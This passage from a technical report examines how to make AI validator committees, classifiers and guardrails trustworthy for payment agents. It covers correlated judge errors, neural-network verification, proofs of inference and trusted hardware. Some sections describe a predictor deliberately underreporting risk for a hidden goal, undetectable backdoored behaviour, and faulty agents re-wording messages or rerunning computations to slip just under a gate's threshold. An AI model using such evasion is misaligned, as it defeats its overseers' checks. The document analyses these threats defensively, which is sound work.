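Mixing families cuts the risk by about three-fifths, a worthwhile reduction. But the remaining risk is still more than 100 times the figure for independent validators, so a company that multiplies its validators' error rates together will greatly underestimate it. Turkmen and colleagues prove that adding judges with the same correlation lowers the error only to a floor above zero. For a very large committee that required five-sevenths of the votes, the figures in the table would be about 0.6% for different families and 3.5% for one family.

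The correlation also depends on the task. On general-knowledge questions, it was about 0.6 to 0.7 between families. When the models classified film reviews as positive or negative, it averaged 0.9 over all pairs, even though each model was right 91% to 96% of the time. None of these studies measured it for judgements about personal data.

The gains in actual accuracy were small. On the medical questions, a committee of five models chosen for both accuracy and variety had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for a committee of the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the best single model. A method that put more weight on avoiding similar answers added weak models early, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%. A model from a different provider is therefore worth adding only if it is also good at the task.

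Other evidence favors committees. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), one strong model wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and several methods tried to pick the correct one. Agreement among different models worked best on every benchmark that wasn't already close to its maximum score. On one benchmark, it beat checking by a single model by 9.6 percentage points. The paper attributes the gain to the models' different errors, and its formula also includes a floor for the errors they share.

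The type of question may explain part of the difference. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can take many different values, so models that agree are more likely to be right, whereas wrong approvals all count towards the same certificate. Even so, the panel in He and Yu's system for approving cloud changes let through far fewer unsafe changes than a single model. But that comparison doesn't separate the effect of using different models from the effect of requiring several votes.

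### Who writes the batch and what everyone reads

Validators can also make the same mistakes as the agent whose work they check. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% against 41%.

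A validator running the same model as the payment agent that wrote a message may overlook the same personal data that the writer did. The seven agents both write and check messages, so changing one agent's model affects both tasks. The company could reduce this risk by having models from one family write the messages and models from other families check them.

Goel and colleagues report that the mistakes of leading models became more similar as the models became more capable. Replacing a committee's validators with stronger models could therefore lower each validator's error rate without lowering the committee's error rate by the same proportion, because the validators may share more of their remaining mistakes.

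Even very different models can make the same mistake if they read the same false document. In He and Yu's protocol, all votes in a certificate must refer to the same evidence, so an error in that evidence reaches every validator. If the customer file wrongly lists Mrs Okafor as a company, all seven models may conclude that the message is harmless. Using models from different providers wouldn't prevent this, but checking an independent record might.

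Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest three ways to make voting more reliable: adding an outside check, using models with genuinely separate training, and training judges on labelled evidence. An outside check is probably the easiest for the payment agents. A program could compare each message with the names in the customer file and block any match. It would miss misspelt names and block some harmless messages, but it wouldn't misread medical abbreviations.

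The program's check should be a separate requirement, because it could be outvoted if it were one of seven voters. Suppose the committee has a floor of 2% and the program catches 90% of violations, including 90% of those that mislead all the models. Then only 0.2% of violations would mislead all the models and also get past the program. The gain would be much smaller if the program mostly missed the same messages as the models, so the finance office should test the program and the committee together.

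## Proving properties of a learned condition

The finance office can estimate the privacy classifier's miss rate from labelled messages, but the estimate holds only for messages that resemble them. A proof could also cover messages that nobody has written yet, including an attacker's. However, a proof needs an exact statement, and the office trained a classifier because nobody could define "contains personal data" exactly.

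### Statements exact enough to prove

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem using the example of a car that must slow down at stop signs. To state this requirement in terms of camera pixels, someone would have to describe every possible stop sign, in every position, shape and orientation. Anyone who could do that could program the detector directly instead of training a network.

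Narrower statements can be exact:

- *Stability:* if the classifier blocks a message, it also blocks every version with one character changed.
- *Monotonicity:* raising a certain input never lowers the score. If one input counts the words that match names in the customer file, another match should never make a message look safer.
- *Fairness:* replacing "Okafor" with "Smith" in the message about physiotherapy doesn't change the verdict.
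- *Agreement with a known rule:* the classifier passes every message that consists of "Invoice" and a four-digit number.

The office can prove the last statement by running the classifier on every such message, since there are only 10,000. It can also check stability this way for very small changes. A message of 40 characters, drawn from the 95 on an English keyboard, has 3,760 versions with one character changed and about 6.9 million with two changed. With five changed, there are nearly 5 quadrillion, which is too many to run, so the office would have to reason about the network itself.

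None of these statements implies that the classifier is right. If it wrongly passes the physiotherapy message, a proof of stability around that message shows that it wrongly passes all the close variants too.

### A network with two neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1. It computes the score

ReLU(*x* − *y*) + ReLU(*y* − *x*),

where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. Each ReLU is one neuron. Suppose the gate blocks scores of 1.5 or more, and the office wants a proof that it will never block an input in this range.

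The simplest method, *interval bounds*, follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. The difference *x* − *y* lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the score is at most 2. This bound is above 1.5, so the method hasn't proved the property, but it hasn't found an input that the gate would block either.

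The bound is too high because it allows both neurons to output 1 at once. For that, *x* would have to exceed *y* by 1 while *y* exceeded *x* by 1. Splitting the inputs by the sign of *x* − *y* removes this impossible combination:

1. If *x* is at least *y*, the second neuron outputs 0 and the first at most 1, so the score is at most 1.
2. If *x* is less than *y*, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second at most 1, so the score is again at most 1.

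Every input falls into one of the two cases, so no score exceeds 1 and the gate blocks nothing in the range. The true maximum is 1, reached for instance at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0. A verifier can prove that the gate blocks everything in some region by computing a lower bound on the score in the same way.

*Branch and bound* extends this method to larger networks. The verifier computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property or if it finds a counterexample, an input that breaks the property. Otherwise it picks a neuron whose input could still be positive or negative, splits the region there, and repeats the process on each part. With *m* undecided neurons there can be up to 2^*m* parts, or about 3 × 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

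Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) is at most (*z* + 1)/2. Adding this bound for the two neurons gives (*x* − *y* + 1)/2 + (*y* − *x* + 1)/2 = 1, which settles the example without any split. Unlike interval bounds, linear bounds like this one preserve the fact that one neuron's input is the negative of the other's. In larger networks, linear bounds are often too loose to prove a property alone, so verifiers combine them with splitting.

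No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying networks of ReLU neurons is NP-complete. The problem is hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables and clauses such as "*a* or *b* or not *c*", all of which must hold. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the neuron ReLU(*c* − *a* − *b*) outputs 1 when this clause fails and 0 when it holds. The network can add up the outputs of one such neuron per clause and use a few more neurons to rule out fractional inputs. Its total can then be 0 only if the puzzle has a solution, and every solution gives a total of 0. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no method can. The theorem concerns the worst case, so a particular classifier may still be easy to verify.

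### What current verifiers can handle

Verification tools compete every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report 3,373 cases in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

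The networks vary greatly in size:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| sentence classifiers | about 4,000 | variants of a sentence stay in its class | 20 seconds |
| aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | ten rules about turn advice | 116 seconds |
| small image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | tiny pixel changes don't change the class | 100 seconds |
| image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | small pixel changes don't change the class | 100 seconds |
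| image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | changes to one or more pixels don't change the class | 20 minutes on average |

How hard a property is to prove depends more on how many neurons remain undecided than on how many parameters the network has. A change to a single pixel may leave few neurons undecided even in a large network. Another benchmark in the competition uses networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

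Language models use the transformer architecture, so the transformers in the table are the closest comparison for a language-model judge. They have two or three layers, and their designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The judge in Ray's experiments has 7 billion parameters, about 90,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers and about 50 times as many as VGGNet-16.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports tests on two somewhat larger language models, BERT-tiny (4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million). The method bounds how much the output can change when the numbers that represent the text inside the model change slightly. It multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor. Researchers then checked the results with random sampling and deliberate attacks. With a factor of 2, they found no false certificates among 450 cases, but raising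 the factor from 1.5 to 2 cut the share of cases the method could certify at one size of change from 54% to 40%. The safety factor rests on tests, so the result is weaker than a proof. GPT-2 also dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards.

The sentence classifiers are the most useful model for the privacy condition. One recognises when people ask whether they are talking to a robot, and the other recognises medical queries. Each has a single layer of 128 hidden neurons. The designers prepared the verification problem as follows:

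1. They took a sentence from the class that the network should recognise, and generated variants with the same meaning by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing.
2. A much larger language model, Sentence-BERT, converted each variant into a list of numbers, which the designers reduced to 30.
3. They drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the variants.
4. The verifier had to prove that the network puts every point in the box in the right class.

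The proof covers infinitely many points, including ones that correspond to no sentence. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, which may place a new paraphrase outside the box. If the finance office used this design, it could prove that its small classifier blocks everything in a box around variants of "refund for Mrs Okafor's physiotherapy", but it would have no proof that "physio refund, Mrs O." falls inside that box.

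Networks trained to be verifiable are also easier to verify, but less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% as both correct and stable when every colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six networks of this kind, 5% of 60,000 verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

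Verifiers can be wrong. In the competition's main track, the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. Many verifiers also model the network with exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds at every step, so a score very close to the threshold can fall on the other side when the network runs. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require proofs that a separate program can check. The gate would then need to rely only on that program, as in the Lean policies that Sistla and colleagues wrote for Tether.

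### Making the unproven part smaller

If the whole classifier is too large to verify, the office can replace part of it with something simpler. One way to do this is *distillation into rules*, in which the office runs the classifier on many messages and fits a short list of rules to its verdicts, such as "block if the message contains a name from the customer file and a word from the medical list". People can read these rules, and a program can often check every combination of their conditions.

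The gate must then run the rules, because a proof about them doesn't apply to the original classifier. The rules will also miss some messages that the classifier caught. If the two agree on 97% of messages, they disagree on 300 in a month with 10,000 messages. Those 300 could include all 100 that contain personal data, so the office has to measure the rules' miss rate separately. Some of the missed messages will contain abbreviations that aren't on the medical list.

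Another approach combines a few learned tests with a written formula, as QuadSentinel does. For instance, the gate could block any message that contains a name from the customer file, or that refers to a person and reveals something about that person's health. A program can check for the names exactly, and two small classifiers can test the other two conditions. The office can then prove that the gate blocks every message with a listed name, whatever the classifiers return. For other messages, it can prove only that the gate blocks those for which both classifiers return yes.

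This arrangement divides the problem into narrower questions. People can apply the label "refers to a person" more consistently than "contains personal data", and a statistical certificate for each classifier shows which one causes the misses. But even if both classifiers worked perfectly, a message that reveals a person's religion would pass when the person's name isn't in the file.

### Specifications that contain networks

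Xie and colleagues propose putting a learned test into the statement to be proved. For the car, they train a second network to recognise stop signs and call it a *specification network*. The property then becomes "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network slows down". Although both networks are learned, this is an exact statement about their outputs.

To check the property, the verifier assigns a variable to every neuron in both networks and writes an equation relating each neuron's output to its inputs. A solver then searches for an input for which the specification network outputs yes and the driving network outputs an action other than slowing down. If one exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample; otherwise, the property holds for every possible image.

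Xie and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits and traffic signs, using networks with one to three hidden layers of 5 to 35 neurons each. In the property most like the one about the car, a specification network recognised one class of image, and a general classifier had to assign every image that the specification network recognised to that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign classifiers. For the digit classifiers, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it timed out after 30 minutes. They suspect that the traffic-sign classifiers passed because the images had only 16 by 16 pixels. The method worked on these small networks, but the experiments did not include any networks of practical size.

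Such a proof only compares a classifier with the specification network. Suppose a privacy regulator publishes a reference classifier, and the finance office proves that its own classifier blocks everything the reference blocks. The office's classifier then misses only messages that the reference also misses. If the reference passes the physiotherapy message, the proof doesn't show that the office's classifier will block it. If the reference never blocked anything, every classifier would satisfy the property. Xie and colleagues recommend training the specification network on different data, and preferably with a different design, to avoid shared mistakes. But the experiments with committees of models showed that separately trained models can still make many of the same mistakes.

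Specification networks can also restrict a proof to realistic inputs. Counterexamples are often meaningless images that no camera would produce, so Xie and colleagues add a network trained to reproduce ordinary images. If it reproduces an image badly, the image is probably unlike the training data, and the proof excludes it. This produces more informative counterexamples, but excluding unusual inputs is risky for a gate, because an attacker may deliberately send an unusual message that the proof does not cover.

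For the payment agents, the gate can get the same guarantee more simply by running both classifiers and blocking a message if either one flags it. It then blocks everything that the reference blocks, without any proof. A reference classifier small enough to verify is also small enough to run on every message. The proof is more valuable when a network has to be right before anyone deploys it, or when overriding it at the last moment would be dangerous.

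### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs about whole AI systems and their effects on the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. It argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety to this standard.

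The payment cap suits this approach well because the world model needs little more than accounts, amounts and days, and the specification is a sum. The privacy condition is much harder to fit. Whether a message reveals anything depends partly on what the reader of the bank statement already knows, so the world model would have to include what people know.

Critics doubt that such models can be accurate enough. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about the physical world apply only to rough approximations of it, and that the most serious threats involve systems too complex to model precisely. A similar objection applies to specifications. Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper discussed above, and his colleagues wrote in 2026 that defining harm well enough to withstand a capable system's search for loopholes would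 arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee with written assumptions is still useful, because people can inspect and challenge the assumptions. A monitor can also compare what happens with what the world model predicts, and raise an alarm when they diverge. This doesn't help if the harm is irreversible by the time the alarm goes off, so monitoring is more useful for a power grid that drifts slowly out of range than for a payment.

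*Safeguarded AI* describes the largest test of these ideas, a £59 million programme by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Under Dalrymple, ARIA planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. General AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought they would soon acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million went to mathematical tools instead. She also considers timely international agreement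 on gatekeepers less likely than before.

The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on tools that let AI agents write software, hardware designs and other products together with proofs that they are correct. Cybersecurity comes first. The verification competition offers some support for the expectation that AI can speed up this kind of work. Vibecheck's developers built the tool in two months with Claude Code, and it came second, settling 3,108 cases.

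The new direction favours problems where people can state exactly what they want, such as which connections a firewall must refuse. Ammann writes that as proof search grows, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, so the programme is also developing ways for people to examine both. Even if AI agents could prove any true statement about the privacy classifier, the finance office would still have to define personal data and decide which statements were worth proving.

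### Safety from the way a model is trained

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a certain way of training is unlikely to produce a dangerous network, however large the network is. They don't try to prove a property of a finished network.

Scientist AI centres on a predictor that estimates how likely a statement is to be true, given its training data. The data records most text as something a person wrote, not as fact, so that the predictor explains people's goals rather than adopting them. Training rewards the predictor for matching the probabilities that follow from its data and starting assumptions, never for what happens after somebody uses its answers.

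Before releasing an answer, a guardrail then uses the predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It withholds the answer if releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by more than a set factor. For example, a rise in probability from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the odds by about ten. This is a learned condition, and the main worry is that a capable predictor might deliberately report low risks to pursue a hidden goal.

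Bengio and colleagues consider harms that require many such false reports. To cause such a harm, a predictor has to underestimate the danger on many questions in a coordinated way. They argue that few predictors would do this by chance, and that training does not directly favour those that do.

To turn this into a bound, they group predictors into bands by their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the target. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random. Let *C* be the largest factor by which training can multiply this share in any band. The theorem is

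probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

The proof is that wherever training ends, the predictor is in some band, and in every band the share of dangerous predictors is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. These numbers are only illustrative, because Bengio and colleagues argue that *C* and *R* are small but don't measure either.

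Both would be difficult to measure. Random networks are almost never accurate, so nobody could sample enough accurate ones to count the dangerous ones among them. Training without rewards for consequences makes a small *C* more plausible, but dangerous predictors might still share some feature that training favours. The theorem excludes this only by assuming a limit on *C*.

One objection is that a network could develop a goal during training even though nothing rewards it. Bengio and colleagues reply that the network would still have to make coordinated false reports to cause the harm, so the same bound applies. Another objection is that a model may have learned more than it reports. Their predictor must explain its conclusions in ordinary-language statements and rate those statements for truth, but they acknowledge that some of what it has learned might never appear in words.

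The argument also leaves out much of what the finance office needs. It excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it doesn't cover a predictor that fails to recognise "physio" as medical. It doesn't cover hidden instructions in an invoice, and it applies to one predictor, not to a committee of seven. It measures harm using the probabilities that the training data supports, which may be wrong. It would mainly help against a judge that passes forbidden messages on purpose. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as one layer, to be combined with independent verification and operational controls.

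Inspecting the finished model can't in general replace an argument about its training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden behaviour that no efficient test detects, and some harmful prompts can get past any filter that uses much less computing power than the model it protects. But an argument about training requires evidence about the training itself. Bengio and colleagues specify what data preparation must achieve but don't provide a complete method for it, and concede that their formal condition on training is hard to test from a model's behaviour. An auditor would therefore need records of the data and the training procedure, and a way to confirm that this procedure produced the model now running at the gate.

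## Checking that the condition was computed as specified

External validity requires a deterministic predicate, and a neural network that runs on seven machines may not be one, however good its judgement is.

### Three validators against two

Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and one message in a batch scores 0.4999 on three of the five correct validators' machines and 0.5001 on the other two. All five run the same classifier, but three vote for the batch and two refuse. As with the supplier list that changed during a vote, the two faulty validators decide whether the batch gets a certificate. If they vote for it, two correct validators hold a genuine certificate for a batch that fails their own test.

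The faulty validators can also use the split to block the group. They send their first votes only to the three validators that accepted the batch, and then stop responding. Those three now hold a first certificate, but they can't supply five second votes, so the leader's time runs out. The next leader collects reports from the five correct validators, finds the certificate and has to propose the same batch again. The two validators that refused it get 0.5001 again and refuse again, so the group can neither accept this batch nor move on to another. The protocol could let validators skip their own test when they see a certificate, but then two correct validators would help to carry out a batch that had failed their tests.

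Few ordinary messages score this close to the threshold, but a faulty agent that can run the classifier may try different wordings until one scores almost exactly 0.5. Rounding the scores doesn't help, because it only moves the boundary. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.4999 and 0.5001 both become 0.5, but 0.4499 becomes 0.4 and 0.4501 becomes 0.5.

### Why the same model gives different scores

Neural networks mostly use *floating-point* numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, so the computer may have to round after every addition. With three digits, 1,230 + 4 = 1,234 rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced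 102 different totals.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that when language models run, the order varies because the number of requests that the server processes together changes. The software splits long sums differently for small and large groups of requests, so a message's score can depend on how busy the server was. The lab rejects the common explanation that a graphics chip's parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order, because a chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets the same result every time. Different chips and software versions can cause further differences.

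Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of one). It produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". A classifier that returns a single score doesn't generate a long text in which a small difference can grow, but when the score is at the threshold, even a tiny difference can change the verdict.

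### Making every machine compute the same score

One remedy is to fix the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the *kernels*, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on the chip, so that the order no longer depends on how many requests the server processes together. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test, 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 seconds with an improved kernel for one of the operations. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

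These kernels don't guarantee the same result on another type of chip. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents RepOps, a library meant to give the same result on different types of chip. When RepOps multiplies two matrices, it computes the entries of the product in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one by one in a fixed order. On one type of chip, this made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters take 98% longer to run. A model with 1 billion parameters took 58% longer on one chip and 218% longer on another with less memory. RepOps also requires chips that follow the same rounding standard, and it doesn't yet support models spread over several chips.

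*Fixed-point arithmetic* avoids the problem by storing every number as a whole multiple of a small unit, such as 1/1,000. Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter as long as the total fits into the available space. Multiplication and other operations still need rounding, but the designers can specify each rounding step. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) does this for entire language models. The conversion loses some accuracy. On a test text, the most probable next token of the converted Qwen2.5-32B matched that of the original at 86.3% of positions. Two converted Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two question sets. Because conversion slightly changes the judge, the finance office has to set its threshold from the converted judge's scores.

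If the privacy classifier is small, the best choice for the payment agents is probably a fixed-point version that every validator runs. This protects the company against a broken or hijacked machine, but not against the classifier's mistakes about whether a message contains personal data, because all seven validators would make the same ones.

### One evaluation with evidence attached

Only one party needs to run the classifier, provided it attaches evidence that the score is correct. The protocol's predicate then becomes "the evidence is genuine and the score in it is below 0.5", which every validator can test exactly. The definition by Cachin and colleagues already lets a proposal carry such evidence. Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform, divides work in a related way. Cachin and Vukolić report that its first full version separates running programs from ordering their results, and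 that one advantage is support for nondeterministic programs.

A signature may be sufficient evidence that a score was computed as specified. The finance office could run the classifier on its own server and sign each score, although an attacker who took over that server could then approve anything. Alternatively, each validator could compute and sign a score, and the leader would attach five of these to the batch. The predicate tests the median of the five, so everyone who reads the batch reaches the same verdict. At most two of the five scores come from faulty validators, so the median lies within the range of the correct scores. A faulty validator can therefore affect the verdict only if the correct scores fall on both sides of the threshold.

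Stronger evidence is useful when the validators can't run the model because it is too large or its owner keeps the weights secret. It is also useful for convincing outsiders who don't trust the validators.

### A referee for disputes

Verde itself is a method for settling disagreements about what a model's output should have been. It was designed mainly for training, but it also works for a single evaluation:

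1. Two or more providers run the model on the same input. If their answers match, everyone accepts the answer.
2. If the answers differ, each provider sends a referee a list of hashes, one for each operation in the network. Each hash covers the operation's inputs and outputs.
3. The referee finds the first operation for which the two lists differ.
4. If the providers disagree about which operation comes next or what its inputs are, the referee settles this from the published model and the earlier entries.
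5. If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee carries out that one operation and rejects the provider whose output is wrong.

Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the whole model. An honest provider is guaranteed to win any dispute, so at least one provider must be honest. If all the providers agree on a false score, there is no dispute and nobody checks the score. In the payment example, up to two of the seven validators may be faulty, so three should run the classifier to ensure that at least one of them is correct.

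Even with a referee, the providers' machines need to do identical arithmetic. If two honest providers' machines add numbers in different orders, their results can differ, and one provider would lose the resulting dispute despite being honest. Arun and colleagues built RepOps to prevent this. A provider that stops responding during a dispute must eventually lose, or it could delay the verdict indefinitely. But in a network with no limit on delays, an honest provider with a bad connection could lose in the same way. Since the bank can't undo a payment, the gate has to wait until the dispute is over.

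### Hardware that signs what it ran

A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer designed to keep out even the computer's operator. When a program starts there, the hardware records a hash of its code. The hardware can later sign an *attestation* containing this hash and a hash of the program's input and output. Anyone can then check the signature and compare the code's hash with the published program's.

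*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses attestation to prove that a guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program or model that checks what an agent receives and sends. Someone who uses another company's agent normally can't tell whether it has one. The researchers put an open-source guardrail in an enclave on Amazon's cloud, inside a wrapper program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The agent's instructions remain secret. In tests, the researchers altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the attestation 100 times and the agent's response 100 times, and the check detected every change.

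Producing an attestation took about 98 milliseconds, and checking it took about 5. The guardrails and the agent took 25% to 38% longer to run inside the enclave than outside it, and renting the machine cost 19 cents an hour instead of 1. Users also have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys. Enclaves for graphics chips require similar trust. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, notes that Nvidia's stated protection for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, which matters if a possible attacker owns the building where the chip is kept.

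In the safety test, the wrapper called the guard model, Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, through an outside service instead of running it in the enclave. The attestation therefore proves that the published code requested a verdict from this service, but users have to trust that the service ran the right model. The finance office could remove the need for this trust by running its classifier inside the enclave.

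Attestation works even if the computation isn't deterministic, but a faulty agent can then repeat the computation until it gets a lower score. If a message scores 0.5001 on one run and 0.4999 on the next, the agent can present a genuine attestation for 0.4999. To prevent this, either the predicate has to accept only the first score for each message, which requires a record of attempts that the agent can't alter, or the program in the enclave has to be deterministic too.

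### Proofs that need no trusted machine

A *zero-knowledge proof of inference* relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The model's owner publishes a *commitment* to the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. Whoever runs the model then produces a proof that the committed weights give the stated score for a given message. Anyone can check the proof without access to the weights.

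Many of these systems are based on *sumcheck*, a method for checking a large sum without adding it up. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. In a small example, a prover claims that the four values of the formula *h*(*x*, *y*) = 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy*, with *x* and *y* each 0 or 1, add up to 11.

1. The prover adds up over *y* only and sends the result, 2 + 7*x*. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets 2 + 9 = 11, as claimed.
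2. The checker picks a random number for *x*, say 4. The prover's formula gives 30, so the prover now has to show that *h*(4, *y*) adds up to 30 over *y*.
3. The prover sends *h*(4, *y*) = 9 + 12*y*. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 9 + 21 = 30.
4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 69, and the checker confirms that *h*(4, 5) is also 69.

If the true sum is 11 and the prover claims 12, the prover's first formula has to be false, for example 2 + 8*x*. This agrees with the true formula only at *x* = 0, so a random *x* almost always leaves the prover with another false claim. The last step then exposes the error, unless the checker happens to pick one of the few numbers where a false formula agrees with the true one. The method saves no work with two variables, but with 30 variables the checker needs only 30 rounds to check a sum of about a billion terms.

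Most of a neural network layer's outputs are sums of products, so sumcheck can turn a claim about the final score into a claim about the layer before it, and repeat this layer by layer back to the message and the weights. The checker then compares the message with the one in the batch, and the weights with the commitment. For operations that aren't sums, such as ReLU, the prover shows that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

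The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around to zero at a large prime, as a clock does at twelve. This is another reason for converting the model to whole numbers. Because the numbers wrap around, a false result could pass if it differed from the true one by a multiple of the prime. Solberg proves limits on all the intermediate values to rule this out.

### From GPT-2 to 400 billion parameters

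In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program. Sanjaya and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 1,560 times for zkGPT, an earlier system for the small model GPT-2. zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove a computation on 64 tokens that ran in under a tenth of a second. Sanjaya and colleagues then made the proving up to 6.84 times faster by dividing the proof into linked parts and computing them in parallel.

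Sable reduces the factor to between 41 and 50, compared with running the same whole-number model. On a single graphics chip, it proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proved outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters but uses only 16.15 billion for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the next token after a given text, which is enough for a judge that answers "yes" or "no" but not for a long reply.

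The table compares the three kinds of evidence. The times come from different hardware and tasks, so only large differences mean much.

| Evidence | Model size (parameters) | Whom or what to trust | Producing the evidence | Checking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referee (Verde, 2025) | 8 billion | one honest provider | each run 98% longer, at least two runs | one operation if there is a dispute |
| Enclave (Proof-of-Guardrail, 2026) | 8 billion, outside the enclave | Amazon and the model service | 25–38% longer, plus 0.1 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
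| Proof (zkLLM, 2024) | 7 billion | cryptography | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Proof (Sable, 2026) | 32 billion | cryptography | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds |
| Proof (FlashProve, 2026) | 400.7 billion | cryptography | about 111 tokens per second | – |

The figures for zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), which also proposes a much faster check. The prover commits to all the intermediate values in about 6 milliseconds, then reveals only those along one path through the network. Checking them takes about 12 milliseconds. But checking one path can miss a change elsewhere, so this method is better suited to catching a provider that has swapped the whole model than to determining whether a score is 0.4999 or 0.5001.

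Some published figures deserve caution. *NanoZK* (2026) measured proofs of complete network blocks only up to a width of 128 and extrapolated to GPT-2, whose width is 768. According to noze, outsiders could not rerun the benchmarks that the firm Attestable had published by August 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it examined offered proofs of inference as a product, and classed the technique as still needing research and development.

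For a daily batch of payments, checking a proof is now a bigger obstacle than producing one. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, and a wait of a minute and a half hardly matters. But each validator needs 19 seconds on one processor core to check Sable's proof, whereas running the model takes about two seconds on the graphics chip. Validators that have the weights and a suitable chip can get the score faster by computing it themselves.

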